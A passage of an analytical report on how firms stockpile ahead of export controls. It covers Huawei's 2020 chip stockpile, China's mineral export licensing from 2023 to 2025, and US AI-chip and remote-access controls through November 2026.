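The timing does not fit a simple version of Barrett's explanation. Inventories grew most in 2019, yet cash flow rose by 22 per cent that year. In 2020, when cash flow collapsed, the value of inventories hardly changed.

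Huawei's debt to suppliers probably connects the two explanations. It fell by 60.8 billion yuan in 2020, more than the drop in cash flow. At the end of 2019 Huawei was taking about 91 days to pay its suppliers, so it would have paid for many of its late-2019 purchases in 2020. After the cut-off in September 2020, it received fewer deliveries on credit, so it added less new debt as it paid off the old. By the end of 2020 it was taking only 48 days to pay, possibly because some suppliers wanted their money sooner. The accounts don't show how much of the debt was for stockpiled chips.

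Huawei also wrote 3.8 billion yuan off the value of its inventories in 2019 and 11.3 billion in 2020, compared with 5 million in 2018. It attributed the losses in 2019 and 2020 to raw materials and half-finished goods that the American restrictions might have made useless.

A product needs all its parts, so production can continue only until the first part runs out. Suppose a phone maker holds twelve months' supply of screens and cameras but only four months' supply of processors. It can make phones for four months, and will then have eight months' supply of screens and cameras that it cannot use. Buying more screens before the deadline would only have added to the unused stock.

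In 2020 Huawei set aside another 11.2 billion yuan for expected losses on purchase contracts it couldn't cancel, for parts it might no longer need. Together with that year's write-downs, this came to 22.5 billion yuan, about a third of its net profit. Huawei later reversed some of these provisions because it had overestimated the losses.

Huawei's high profit in 2021 is poor evidence that the stockpile had protected the company. Huawei reported a net profit of 113.7 billion yuan, far more than in 2020, even though its revenue had fallen by 29 per cent. However, it gained 57.4 billion yuan before tax from selling Honor, xFusion and other businesses.

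### Did the stockpile fail or buy time?

Barrett judged in March 2021 that the stockpile had failed, draining Huawei's cash without saving its phone business. An analyst at Counterpoint Research expected the chips to run out by mid-2021. Later figures support Barrett's view of the phone business. At the start of 2023, Huawei hoped to sell only 30 million phones that year, an eighth of its 2019 sales.

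The opposite view is that the stock kept Huawei going until Chinese factories could make its chips. On 29 August 2023 it launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors. CSIS treats the phone as Huawei's return to the 5G market and reports that Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones of all kinds in 2023 and 60 million in 2024.

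Huawei's stock of phone processors was much too small to last the nearly three years between TSMC's final deliveries and the Mate 60 Pro. Even if the processors lasted until the middle of 2021, they covered only about nine months at near-normal sales. Huawei could make the rest last longer by saving them for expensive models, but it gave up most of its customers to do so.

The argument is stronger for networks. Two years' supply of the main base-station chips would have lasted until about September 2022, and according to CSIS, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. Those early chips were for mining cryptocurrency and simpler than a phone processor, so they do not prove that SMIC could have supplied Huawei's base stations by then. But the gap was far shorter than for phones, and Huawei's carrier revenue had fallen only slightly by the end of 2021.

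SMIC would probably have reached 7 nanometres at about the same time even if Huawei had not stockpiled chips. It had been developing the process behind the Mate 60 Pro's processor since at least early 2020, before Huawei lost access to TSMC. China's government spent more than $100 billion on making the country self-sufficient in chips, and BIS approved licences for sales to SMIC worth nearly $42 billion between November 2020 and April 2021.

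The stock protected Huawei as a customer with the money and engineers to use those factories. Huawei spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2021, slightly more than in 2020, despite losing over a quarter of its revenue. Without chips for base stations, it would also have lost much of its network revenue and found this spending harder to maintain. CSIS found no significant loss of skill at Huawei's chip-design unit.

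It is uncertain how much harder it would have been for Huawei to survive without its stockpile. China's state-owned operators might have delayed their 5G networks until Huawei could supply them again, and the government might have paid for Huawei's research. BIS also licensed sales of less advanced chips to Huawei. The company's raw materials were worth slightly more at the end of 2021 than a year earlier, and its advance payments to suppliers had almost tripled, so it was evidently still buying parts and not surviving on the old stock alone.

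It is hard to tell from Huawei's later products how long the stock lasted. The Mate 60 Pro contained memory chips from SK Hynix, a South Korean company that said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the American restrictions. The chips could have come from Huawei's old stock or from a later purchase through an intermediary. The same doubt applies to Huawei's AI processors. TSMC made them before the cut-off, but Huawei later evaded the controls by obtaining more TSMC-made processor dies through intermediaries.

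## China's export controls on minerals, 2023 to 2025: with and without notice

Huawei had more than two years to prepare for the loss of its chips. Foreign buyers of Chinese minerals had four to six weeks' notice of the early export controls, which began in 2023, and no notice of those imposed between December 2024 and April 2025. We can therefore compare buyers who had time to order before the controls took effect with buyers who did not.

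Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, and germanium also goes into fibre-optic cable and infrared sensors. Battery makers use graphite for the anode, one of a battery's two electrodes. Antimony goes into flame retardants and ammunition. China produces more than 90 per cent of the world's gallium and germanium, according to *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a study based on Chinese customs data.

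The early rules required export licences rather than banning exports outright. Exporters had to apply to China's Ministry of Commerce and say who would use the mineral and for what.

### Controls with four to six weeks' notice

The ministry announced the control on gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, and it took effect on 1 August. It announced the graphite control on 20 October 2023, effective 1 December, and the antimony control on 15 August 2024, effective 15 September.

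| Mineral | Notice | Normal month (tonnes) | Last month before or during the change (tonnes) | Next month (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 29 days | 7.9 | 7.6 (July 2023) | About 0 |
| Germanium | 29 days | 3.7 | 8.8 (July 2023) | 0 |
| Flake graphite | 42 days | 6,415 | 23,502 (November 2023) | 1,427 |
| Spherical graphite | 42 days | 4,371 | 12,186 (November 2023) | 948 |
| Antimony products | 31 days | 3,615 | 6,533 (September 2024) | 190 |

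A normal month here means the monthly average over 2022 for gallium and germanium, over January to September 2023 for graphite, and over January to July 2024 for antimony.

Germanium exports in July 2023 were 2.4 times the normal level, so buyers got about 1.4 months' extra supply. The normal level is based on the 2022 total in *China allows a trickle of critical minerals exports ahead of graphite curbs*, a news report from November 2023.

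China's gallium exports did not rise above their normal level in July 2023. The Manila Times (2023) reported that they rose by 373 per cent from June, but June's exports were only about 1.6 tonnes. July's 7.6 tonnes were slightly below the 2022 monthly average given by Razdan in *China's gallium export volume for December hit highest level since July*. Buyers may still have hurried, because exports had been weak all year.

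A mining executive had expected much more stockpiling. She said chipmakers typically held three to six months' worth of strategic materials and could increase that to nine, according to Fastmarkets' *China restrictions on gallium and germanium 'harmful' to US chipmakers*. Some chipmakers may have done so by buying from traders' stocks, but China's July exports of gallium and germanium were too small for buyers as a group to add three months' supply of either metal.

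The graphite surge was the largest. In November 2023, exports of flake graphite, the natural mineral, reached 3.7 times the normal level, and exports of spherical graphite, which producers make from flake for battery anodes, reached 2.8 times. The normal levels come from Fastmarkets' *China to impose export controls on graphite-related items* and the November figures from its *China's graphite exports plunge in December after introduction of export controls*. Two reports using broader customs categories found a similar jump. Silva (2024) put November's exports at 2.6 times the average, and Energy Connects' *Chinese Exports of Battery Material Graphite Plunge on Controls* (2024) gave figures that imply at least 2.6 times.

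Graphite buyers had two weeks' more notice than gallium buyers, and the market was weak when they were ordering. Exports of flake graphite in the first nine months of 2023 were 23 per cent lower than a year earlier, so producers probably had material to spare. The control did not cover most synthetic graphite, and Wachtmeister found no significant drop in synthetic graphite exports when the control began.

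Antimony buyers started slowly. Exports in August 2024 were only 12 per cent higher than in July, according to Metalswire's *China's Antimony Exports Surge in August Ahead of New Export Limits* (2024). Metalnomist's *China's Antimony Exports Surge Ahead of Export Controls* (2024) reported that exports of antimony metal alone rose from 267 to 423 tonnes, but were below the 578 tonnes of August 2023. The main rush came in September, even though the control began halfway through the month. Over the two months, buyers got about 0.9 months' extra supply. Antimony was already scarce worldwide, which probably limited how much they could buy.

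### Telling payback from licensing delays

Exports of all these minerals collapsed once the controls began. Part of the fall came from buyers ordering less because they had stockpiled earlier, but exporters were also waiting for licences. Customs data cannot separate the two causes because they record only shipments that took place.

Adding up the months before and after sets a limit on payback. Buyers cannot skip more orders than they placed early. If early purchases exceeded normal by E, and exports later fell short of normal by S, then at least

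S − E

must have some other cause.

| Mineral | Extra exports before the control (months of normal exports) | Shortfall afterwards (months of normal exports) | Period of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 0 | 3.9 | August to December 2023 |
| Germanium | 1.4 | 3.7 | August to December 2023 |
| Flake graphite | 2.7 | 2.3 | December 2023 to February 2024 |
| Spherical graphite | 1.8 | 2.2 | December 2023 to February 2024 |
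| Antimony products | 0.9 | 4.0 | October 2024 to March 2025 |

On this measure, earlier stockpiling explains none of the gallium shortfall and less than half of the germanium shortfall. Germanium exports had been above normal since January 2023, so buyers may have started stockpiling it before the announcement. Even if they stored all of that extra metal, it would equal about three months' exports, which is less than the shortfall.

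The timing also suggests that licensing held back exports. A germanium trader shipped nothing in August 2023 because it was still waiting for a permit, which took about 45 working days, according to Mining Weekly's *China exported no germanium, gallium in Aug after export curbs* (2023). An exporter who applied on 1 August could expect an answer in early October. The ministry confirmed on 21 September that it had issued some licences (Reuters, 2023), and small shipments resumed in October. Gallium exports were back to 7.3 tonnes by December. Germanium exports reached only 3.3 tonnes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China's Gallium Exports Recovered in December Last Year... Germanium 'Not Yet'*, but that was close to their 2022 average.

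For flake graphite, buyers using up their stockpiles could account for the whole fall in exports. The extra 2.7 months' supply would have lasted until late February, and Fastmarkets' *China's Jan-Feb graphite exports plunge amid export controls* (2024) quoted sources who said that November's purchases had given customers enough stock until that month. Licensing delays may also have contributed. In January a trader told Fastmarkets that most exporters were still waiting for licences, but that the trader's own clients had stock for the first quarter.

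Prices help to separate the two causes. When buyers are using up their stocks, they have no reason to bid up the price abroad. When licences hold back exports, unsold stock pushes the price down in China, while buyers competing for the remaining supply push it up elsewhere. Antimony followed the second pattern. Between 15 August and 19 November 2024 its price fell by 11.5 per cent in China, while European and American prices reached record highs, according to Reuters' *China's Oct antimony shipments plunge on latest export limits*. Graphite traders reported no significant effect on the international market. The European price of flake graphite rose by about 8 per cent in the month to mid-January, but shipping costs were also rising because of the crisis in the Red Sea.

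Chinese shipments of gallium and germanium to the United States and the Netherlands stopped in August 2023, and Wachtmeister found that they had not resumed by October 2025, although Japan and Germany received supplies again within months. An American buyer with two or three months' extra stock would have needed new supplies by the end of 2023. The first gallium licences went to companies that would use the metal, not to traders, according to Fastmarkets' *China grants gallium, germanium export licences; hafnium prices stable; indium fundamentals weak*.

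### Why antimony buyers ran short

By August 2024, the earlier controls seemed to have set a pattern. Creamer Media's *China's exports of critical minerals recover after curbs imposed* (2024) described exports spiking, dropping steeply and then recovering, and suggested that antimony buyers could expect the same. A buyer who believed this would have aimed for about three months of extra stock.

Even 0.9 months' extra supply of antimony would have been too little. China sent none to the European Union from October 2024 until at least March 2025, according to Creamer Media's *China export controls freeze antimony shipments to EU from October*. In October 2024, about when the extra supply would have run out, an analyst already described European and American warehouse stocks as critically low. European prices peaked in June 2025 at more than five times their January 2023 level. China's exports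 of antimony oxide were still only 180 tonnes in October 2025, compared with several thousand in a normal month, according to SMM's *Antimony oxide exports from China plummeted month-on-month in October* (2025).

A month's notice was long enough for buyers to get through a paperwork delay, but much too short to prepare for licences that were never issued.

### Controls that took effect at once

On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. The order took effect immediately (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46*, 2024).

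This ban is a poor test of what happens without notice, because the trade it prohibited had already stopped. China had sent the United States no gallium or germanium since the controls of August 2023 and no antimony since September 2024. Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers* found that American industry did not reduce its use of gallium and germanium, partly because buyers turned to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers. Some of that metal may originally have come from China, since Japan and Germany still imported Chinese gallium.

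The ban also covered resale through other countries, which made traders more cautious. One European trader asked why anyone would risk their Chinese supply "for a small US sale", according to Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*.

In February 2025 China began requiring export licences for tungsten, indium, bismuth, tellurium and molybdenum on the day it announced the rule. It did the same on 4 April for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong permanent magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The commerce ministry's order, *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (MOFCOM, 2025), covers the metals and also magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium. It made no exception for orders already placed.

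Rare earth magnets are a better test of the effect of licensing. Exports fell by 73 per cent in May. Buyers had no official notice of the controls, so they had little or no extra stock to use up, and most of the fall must have come from licensing. Some of the affected magnets may not have needed a licence, because customs officers could hold any shipment while they checked whether it needed one.

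Magnet exports had recovered by July and August, and in the months after the gap they averaged 25 per cent more than before the control. Some of that increase may have come from buyers rebuilding their stocks and making them larger than before.

The interruption lasted about as long as the one for graphite, but magnet buyers had only their ordinary stocks to draw on. If a factory received 27 per cent of its usual magnets in May, in line with the average, and half in June, it would have needed about 1.2 months' supply in stock to keep running, plus enough to replace whatever it had missed in April. A factory whose supplier got no licence until July would have needed nearly three months' supply. Buyers who ran short could sometimes find magnets outside China, but press reports in July put their prices about 30 per cent above Chinese prices.

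Buyers of the raw metals fared worse. Exports of dysprosium oxide did not resume in significant quantities until August 2025, and then went only to South Korea and Japan. The European price rose by as much as 289 per cent.

Over a longer period, notice made little difference to how much China exported. Sinolytics' *China's export controls* found that exports of magnets and molybdenum, which China controlled without notice, later exceeded their earlier levels. Exports of bismuth and tellurium, also controlled without notice, fell and stayed low, as did exports of antimony, which China controlled after a month's notice. After the first few months, supply depended on how many licences the ministry granted.

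### Did buyers stock up on other minerals?

After July 2023, companies could have made a reasonable guess about which minerals China would control next. In February 2024 the consultancy Trivium published a list of the 12 minerals it considered most likely to face Chinese export controls. Tungsten ranked first, and the list also included indium, antimony and bismuth. China imposed controls on all four within a year.

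The customs data show little sign that buyers acted on such guesses. The graphite control surprised the market, according to Fastmarkets, and exports of both spherical and flake graphite had been falling until then. Exports of antimony metal were 32 per cent lower in the first eight months of 2024 than a year earlier, even with the increase in August.

Antimony prices rose in both China and Europe before the announcement. The shortage is the more likely cause, since exports fell while prices rose, but Wachtmeister suggests that traders may have been anticipating a control. The shortage may also have prevented some buyers from stockpiling.

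Buyers stockpiled again in April 2025, when S&P Global (2025) reported a surge in buying of minerals for defence and chips as trade relations broke down. Its main examples were gallium and germanium, whose export China had controlled for almost two years. China exported only 300 kilograms of gallium in March 2025, 75 per cent less than a year earlier, according to *China's export controls are curbing critical mineral shipments to the world* (Jackson and Lv, 2025). Buyers must have been competing mostly for metal that was already outside China.

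Licensing makes it hard to build a stock after a control begins. A graphite licence covers one order and lasts six months. TechSpot reported that approval of a gallium or germanium shipment could take 30 to 80 days in 2024. The exporter must also give the ministry the contract and the user's name, so the ministry can easily spot an order for far more than a factory needs. The best time to stockpile a mineral is therefore before its first control, but buyers of graphite and antimony apparently stockpiled little then.

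### The position in December 2026

On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths, to start on 8 November, and on some battery materials and foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. This time buyers had a month's notice, but China suspended the new rules for a year after the American and Chinese presidents met on 30 October. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The April 2025 licensing rules for the other seven rare earths remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

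China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). It later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 but still bans sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

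In early December 2026, buyers of the five additional rare earths had about five weeks left to order without a licence, slightly less than graphite buyers had in 2023. American buyers of gallium had more than seven weeks, but their suppliers still needed licences under the 2023 rule. If approval took as long as in 2024, some orders placed in December would not leave China before the ban could return.

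## AI chip control rounds, 2022 to 2026

Foreign buyers of Chinese minerals had at most six weeks' official notice. Chinese buyers of AI chips have usually had more warning of new American controls, from speeches, leaks and press reports. The table compares five rounds. The figures for the first four come from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) and SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues. For the fifth there is only press reporting, mainly The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026).

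| First public warning | In force | Good | Early purchases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in September 2022 | October 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100 | No estimate | CSIS |
| October 2023 at the latest | 17 November 2023 | Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Some part of $9 billion of sales | CSIS |
| Press report in August 2024 | 2 to 31 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Up to 13 million stacks | Patel and colleagues |
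| Debate over the controls from January 2025 | April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 | No estimate | CSIS |
| Press reports by late August 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Remote use of advanced chips abroad | Enquiries only, no amount | The Business Times |

### The chip rounds of 2022, 2023 and 2025

The October 2022 rule stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and its upcoming successor, the H100. Some Chinese firms already owned many A100s. The hedge fund High-Flyer, parent of the AI company DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 by mid-2022, but its founder said he wanted them for larger experiments and did not mention sanctions. Firms that had not bought early lost little, because Nvidia soon sold them the slightly weaker A800 and H800. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s, which slowed the links between chips without reducing each chip's processing power.

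American officials knew by December 2022 that these chips defeated the purpose of the rule, according to CSIS, but BIS did not restrict them until October 2023. In the year between the two rounds, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion. That figure is an upper limit on early purchases, because it also includes ordinary orders and chips that few buyers used for AI. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a note on the 2023 rule by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cites press reports that BIS would update its controls at least once a year. From then on, buyers had reason to expect further rounds.

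Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. The H100 had 6.7 times its computing performance, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), but the H20 ran trained models well. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. The US government began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025, and by September it had indicated that it would grant one. Nvidia still had several hundred thousand H20s to sell at that point, so buyers probably had not bought all they could before the April rule.

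### The memory that reached China in 2024

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. Without enough HBM, the processor is often idle. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make 97 per cent of the world's supply. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most advanced AI chip in volume production in 2025, needs eight stacks of HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

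CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the United States had no country-wide limit on sales of HBM to China before December 2024. Chinese firms had warning of one from nine months of US government signals, by AI Frontiers' count, and from a leak of the plan to Bloomberg in August. Most of the rule took effect on 2 December, the day BIS (2024) put it on public display, but exporters of HBM had until 31 December to comply in full. Buyers therefore had about four months when they knew roughly what was planned, and another four weeks when they knew the exact terms and the deadline.

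Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Samsung supplied 7 million of those in the last four weeks. Even if it had sold the other 4.4 million within the preceding nine months, its sales in the final month would have been about 14 times the monthly average for that period. The 7 million figure is somewhat uncertain, because the same study also describes Samsung's rush as lasting a quarter.

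According to a slightly different account in AI Frontiers, Huawei and the Chinese internet company Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, and Chinese firms bought another 7 million after it. That would make Samsung the source of all 13 million, but the 6 million probably includes memory from other suppliers.

Samsung could deliver HBM quickly in 2024 because it had memory to spare and few other customers, having largely failed to sell to the makers of Western AI chips. Huawei's rush to stockpile chips in 2020 had been limited by how much TSMC's factories could produce.

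The four weeks made a large difference. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs. Industry sources told CSIS that about a quarter of 910Cs fail during packaging, the step that joins processors and memory, which would leave about 656,000 working chips. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's total 910C shipments for 2025 at 653,000.

Memory is useful only with processors. Each 910C contains two processor dies, which Huawei had obtained from TSMC through shell companies, in breach of US controls. Officials told CSIS that Huawei had more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues say more than 2.9 million. The higher figure is enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, which would need 11.6 million stacks of memory. China bought 13 million stacks, close to what that many dies would require. Nobody has shown that Huawei planned this match, but the company avoided the mismatched parts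 and write-offs of 2020.

These sales were probably not all legal. Huawei had been under stricter controls of its own since 2020. CSIS says the gap gave Huawei "ample time to legally acquire" HBM, but also that some purchases may have gone through shell companies. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold to other Chinese customers, who passed the memory on.

Chinese firms also bought machines for making memory. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, expected BIS to put it on the Entity List and bought years' worth of tools in 2024, but BIS did not list it. According to one analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT probably had enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027. Unlike stockpiled HBM, the machines are not used up as Huawei builds chips, so they may prove the more valuable purchase if CXMT can learn to make good HBM with them.

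### How long the memory lasted

In March 2025, CSIS reported that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of planned production. Six months later, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run short of it by the end of 2025.

Suppose each 910C uses eight memory stacks, each older, single-die 910B uses four, and a quarter of all chips fail in packaging. Suppose also that Huawei received all the memory and shipped only 910Bs in 2024.

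| | Chips shipped | Stacks of HBM (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained in total | | 13.0 |
| Used in 2024 | 507,000 | 2.7 |
| Used in 2025 | 805,000 | 7.8 |
| Left at the end of 2025 | | 2.5 |

At the 2025 rate of use, 2.5 million stacks would last about four more months, until the end of April 2026. If the chips shipped in 2024 used memory from purchases outside the 13 million, the stock would last until about the end of August. Both dates would be earlier because Baidu and others took some of the stock.

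Reports from 2026 are consistent with these dates. In February, AI Frontiers wrote that Huawei was still relying mainly on its stock of Samsung memory. In September, the memory shortage was plainly affecting prices. Huawei had raised its quoted price for the new Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). TrendForce reported that the price of the older 910C board had also risen, from around 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

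By November, Huawei was asking some customers to find their own HBM, according to a report by The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026). A Shenzhen broker said a unit of HBM3E, an advanced type, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Memory had become much more expensive worldwide, so the price in China would have risen even if Huawei's stock had been intact. Huawei's request to customers is better evidence than the price that its stock was low.

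Huawei had hoped that Chinese factories would be making HBM by then. Forecasts of their output in 2026 ranged from about 2 million stacks (Patel and colleagues) to about 7 million (AI Frontiers). CXMT began making HBM3E, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping some of its own from a source it did not name.

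The early purchases therefore kept Huawei's AI chips in production for between 12 and 21 months after the control. That was longer than its stock of phone processors lasted in 2020 and 2021, but too short for a domestic supplier to take over.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The earlier controls covered chips shipped to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity this way was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The new rule narrows that position considerably.

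Reports of a coming rule had appeared by late August, giving Chinese firms about twelve weeks' warning, but the rush that journalists described came only at the end of that period. On 12 November, The Business Times reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared a spying scandal involving Nvidia would lead to new restrictions. A large Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, other companies had asked data centres about reserving it, and smaller AI firms were considering approaching providers in South-east Asia.

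All of this came from three unnamed people, none of whom mentioned a signed contract. Firms may have quietly reserved capacity in September and October, but if the scandal prompted them, most had a week or less before the rule took effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late August 2026 | Press reports of a coming rule |
| 12 November 2026 | Report of Chinese firms seeking capacity abroad |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule |
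| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| About 19 December 2026 | The savings clause for goods in transit ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Deadline for public comments |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for existing services to obtain a licence |

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies or to companies based in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider each application on its merits. BIS exempts the commercial recommender systems that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

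The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For one chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data centre reaches the threshold when about 760 H100s serve Chinese customers. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a single system over several buildings.

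The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model would take about five months on 760 H100s, if they worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's larger system. The run took 2,788,000 hours of processor time on H800s, which have about the same processing power as H100s. A Chinese firm can therefore still train a model like DeepSeek's best of late 2024 without its provider needing a licence, if it has the data centre's whole allowance to itself. It could not train a model many times larger in any reasonable time.

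Data centres that were already providing more than this amount before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The 90 days apply only to services that were running when BIS published the rule, so Chinese customers cannot use the period to book as much as they like. A company that had reserved chips on 12 November for use from January would probably not qualify, because the data centre was not yet providing anything.

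The savings clause is separate and covers hardware. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms, if they meet certain conditions. This helps a data centre in Thailand whose servers were at sea on 19 November, but not a Chinese customer who wants to rent them, because the limits on remote use apply once the servers are running.

The rule also makes it harder to add chips in the places where Chinese firms rent them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's parent company is headquartered in the United States. Malaysia had become a very large market for Nvidia. A local operator that accepted reservations from Chinese firms in early November, before buying the chips, might now be unable to get them.

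### Why a reservation is not a stockpile

A company can keep unused chips in a warehouse and use them later, but it can't store unused computing time. If it needs 1,000 rented chips and reserves 2,000, it can do more work this month, but it can't save the spare hours for use after the contract ends.

A multi-year rental contract protects the customer against higher rents and against other customers taking the chips. It offers little protection against a government, because the provider still holds the chips and has to obey new rules. Patel and colleagues compared renting chips to China with selling them in 2025, and pointed out that the United States can cut off rented access later. The United States has no practical way, however, to switch off an H800 that has been running in Beijing since 2023.

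Under the break-even rule, a reservation has no holding cost until the rental begins, but it provides no months of cover if the ban applies to existing contracts. Whether to reserve therefore depends on how likely the government is to exempt those contracts. Governments sometimes do, and in early November a Chinese firm could reasonably have hoped for an exemption. However, the government's rule gave existing services only the chance to apply for a licence. The B300s reportedly put up for resale afterwards may have come from operators that had bought chips for customers they could no longer serve.

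A company that rents chips can front-load its computing and store the results, without stockpiling any goods. Suppose it plans to train models on 1,000 chips for a year and learns that its access will end in three months. If it rents 4,000 chips for those three months, it can do the same amount of work and keep the finished models. This works only if the company has its data and code ready and can find 3,000 extra chips at short notice, which was difficult in a year of shortages. The company can't front-load the computing needed to run the models afterwards, because that has to happen when customers ask their questions.

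Data centres have their own reasons to refuse. An operator that expects a ban would have to set aside chips, and perhaps build more space, for a customer it may have to drop within months. Exporters to Russia faced a similar choice in 2022. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule also contains contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements for Chinese customers were legal, so an operator may worry about its past business too.

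### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

While Chinese firms were looking for Nvidia chips abroad, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. The United States had allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers since late 2025, but Beijing had not approved large imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

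Each sale needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments. A US rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires a licence for each sale and limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers. The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese firms by May. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, and that total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips. Under such a limit, at least 400,000 of the chips in Hong Kong could not enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

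The companies clearly wanted more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. The chip was scarce there even though hundreds of thousands of them sat unused across the border from Shenzhen.

Beijing wants Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese maker of AI chips, to grow until China no longer needs Nvidia, and every Nvidia chip that enters China takes a sale from one of them. This gives Beijing a reason to limit purchases, whereas a government that expects to lose a supply would normally want its companies to buy as much as possible while they can, as Japan's did with oil. Officials reportedly asked companies to save Nvidia chips for training and to use Chinese ones for running models.

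In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Beijing would stop discouraging purchases of American chips as soon as Huawei ran out of memory. They also thought the policy might be a bargaining tactic to get permission to buy a better chip. A year later, Huawei was short of memory, and Beijing had relaxed its limits only slightly. Either Beijing was willing to accept a serious shortage to support its own industry, or it still hoped to bargain.

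The limits also make trade data misleading. Chinese companies feared a new American ban, but their own government was stopping them from acting on that fear. An economist who saw few H200s entering mainland China might wrongly conclude that the companies were not worried. In the Russian case the sellers held back instead, but the customs figures would look much the same.

The chips in Hong Kong may still serve as a reserve, even if nobody intended it. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have already passed US export controls. If Washington withdrew its permission for new sales, Beijing could decide to let them into the mainland. US rules can also restrict transfers within a country, so the legality of that move would depend on the terms of the chips' licences. While the chips sit in Hong Kong, they earn nothing and fall further behind newer models.

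### Are the RTX Pro orders front-loading?

By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow it to sell to China. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. By comparison, Nvidia's total revenue from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025 was $17 billion.

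There are good reasons to suspect front-loading. Washington has restricted one chip after another that Nvidia designed or adapted for China. The A800 and H800 were legal to export for about a year, and the H20 was restricted in April 2025. A buyer who has seen this pattern would expect the RTX Pro 5500 to be restricted too and would order quickly. Buying early also costs little when the equipment is used immediately.

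But ordinary demand could explain orders of this size. Chinese companies need far more computing power than they did two years ago, and most alternatives have become scarce or expensive. Beijing is holding back the H200. Huawei's 950DT costs about three times as much as an RTX Pro 5500, and the memory shortage limits how many Huawei can make. The new cards may be the best that companies can get in quantity. The three firms also placed these orders before the scandal at Nvidia made a new round of controls seem more likely.

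The remote-access rule may connect the two explanations. Companies that had read the August reports knew they might lose access to the chips they rented abroad, and cards installed in China were an obvious replacement. If they bought the cards for that reason, they were buying a substitute for the threatened product, as some American importers did before the 2018 tariffs.

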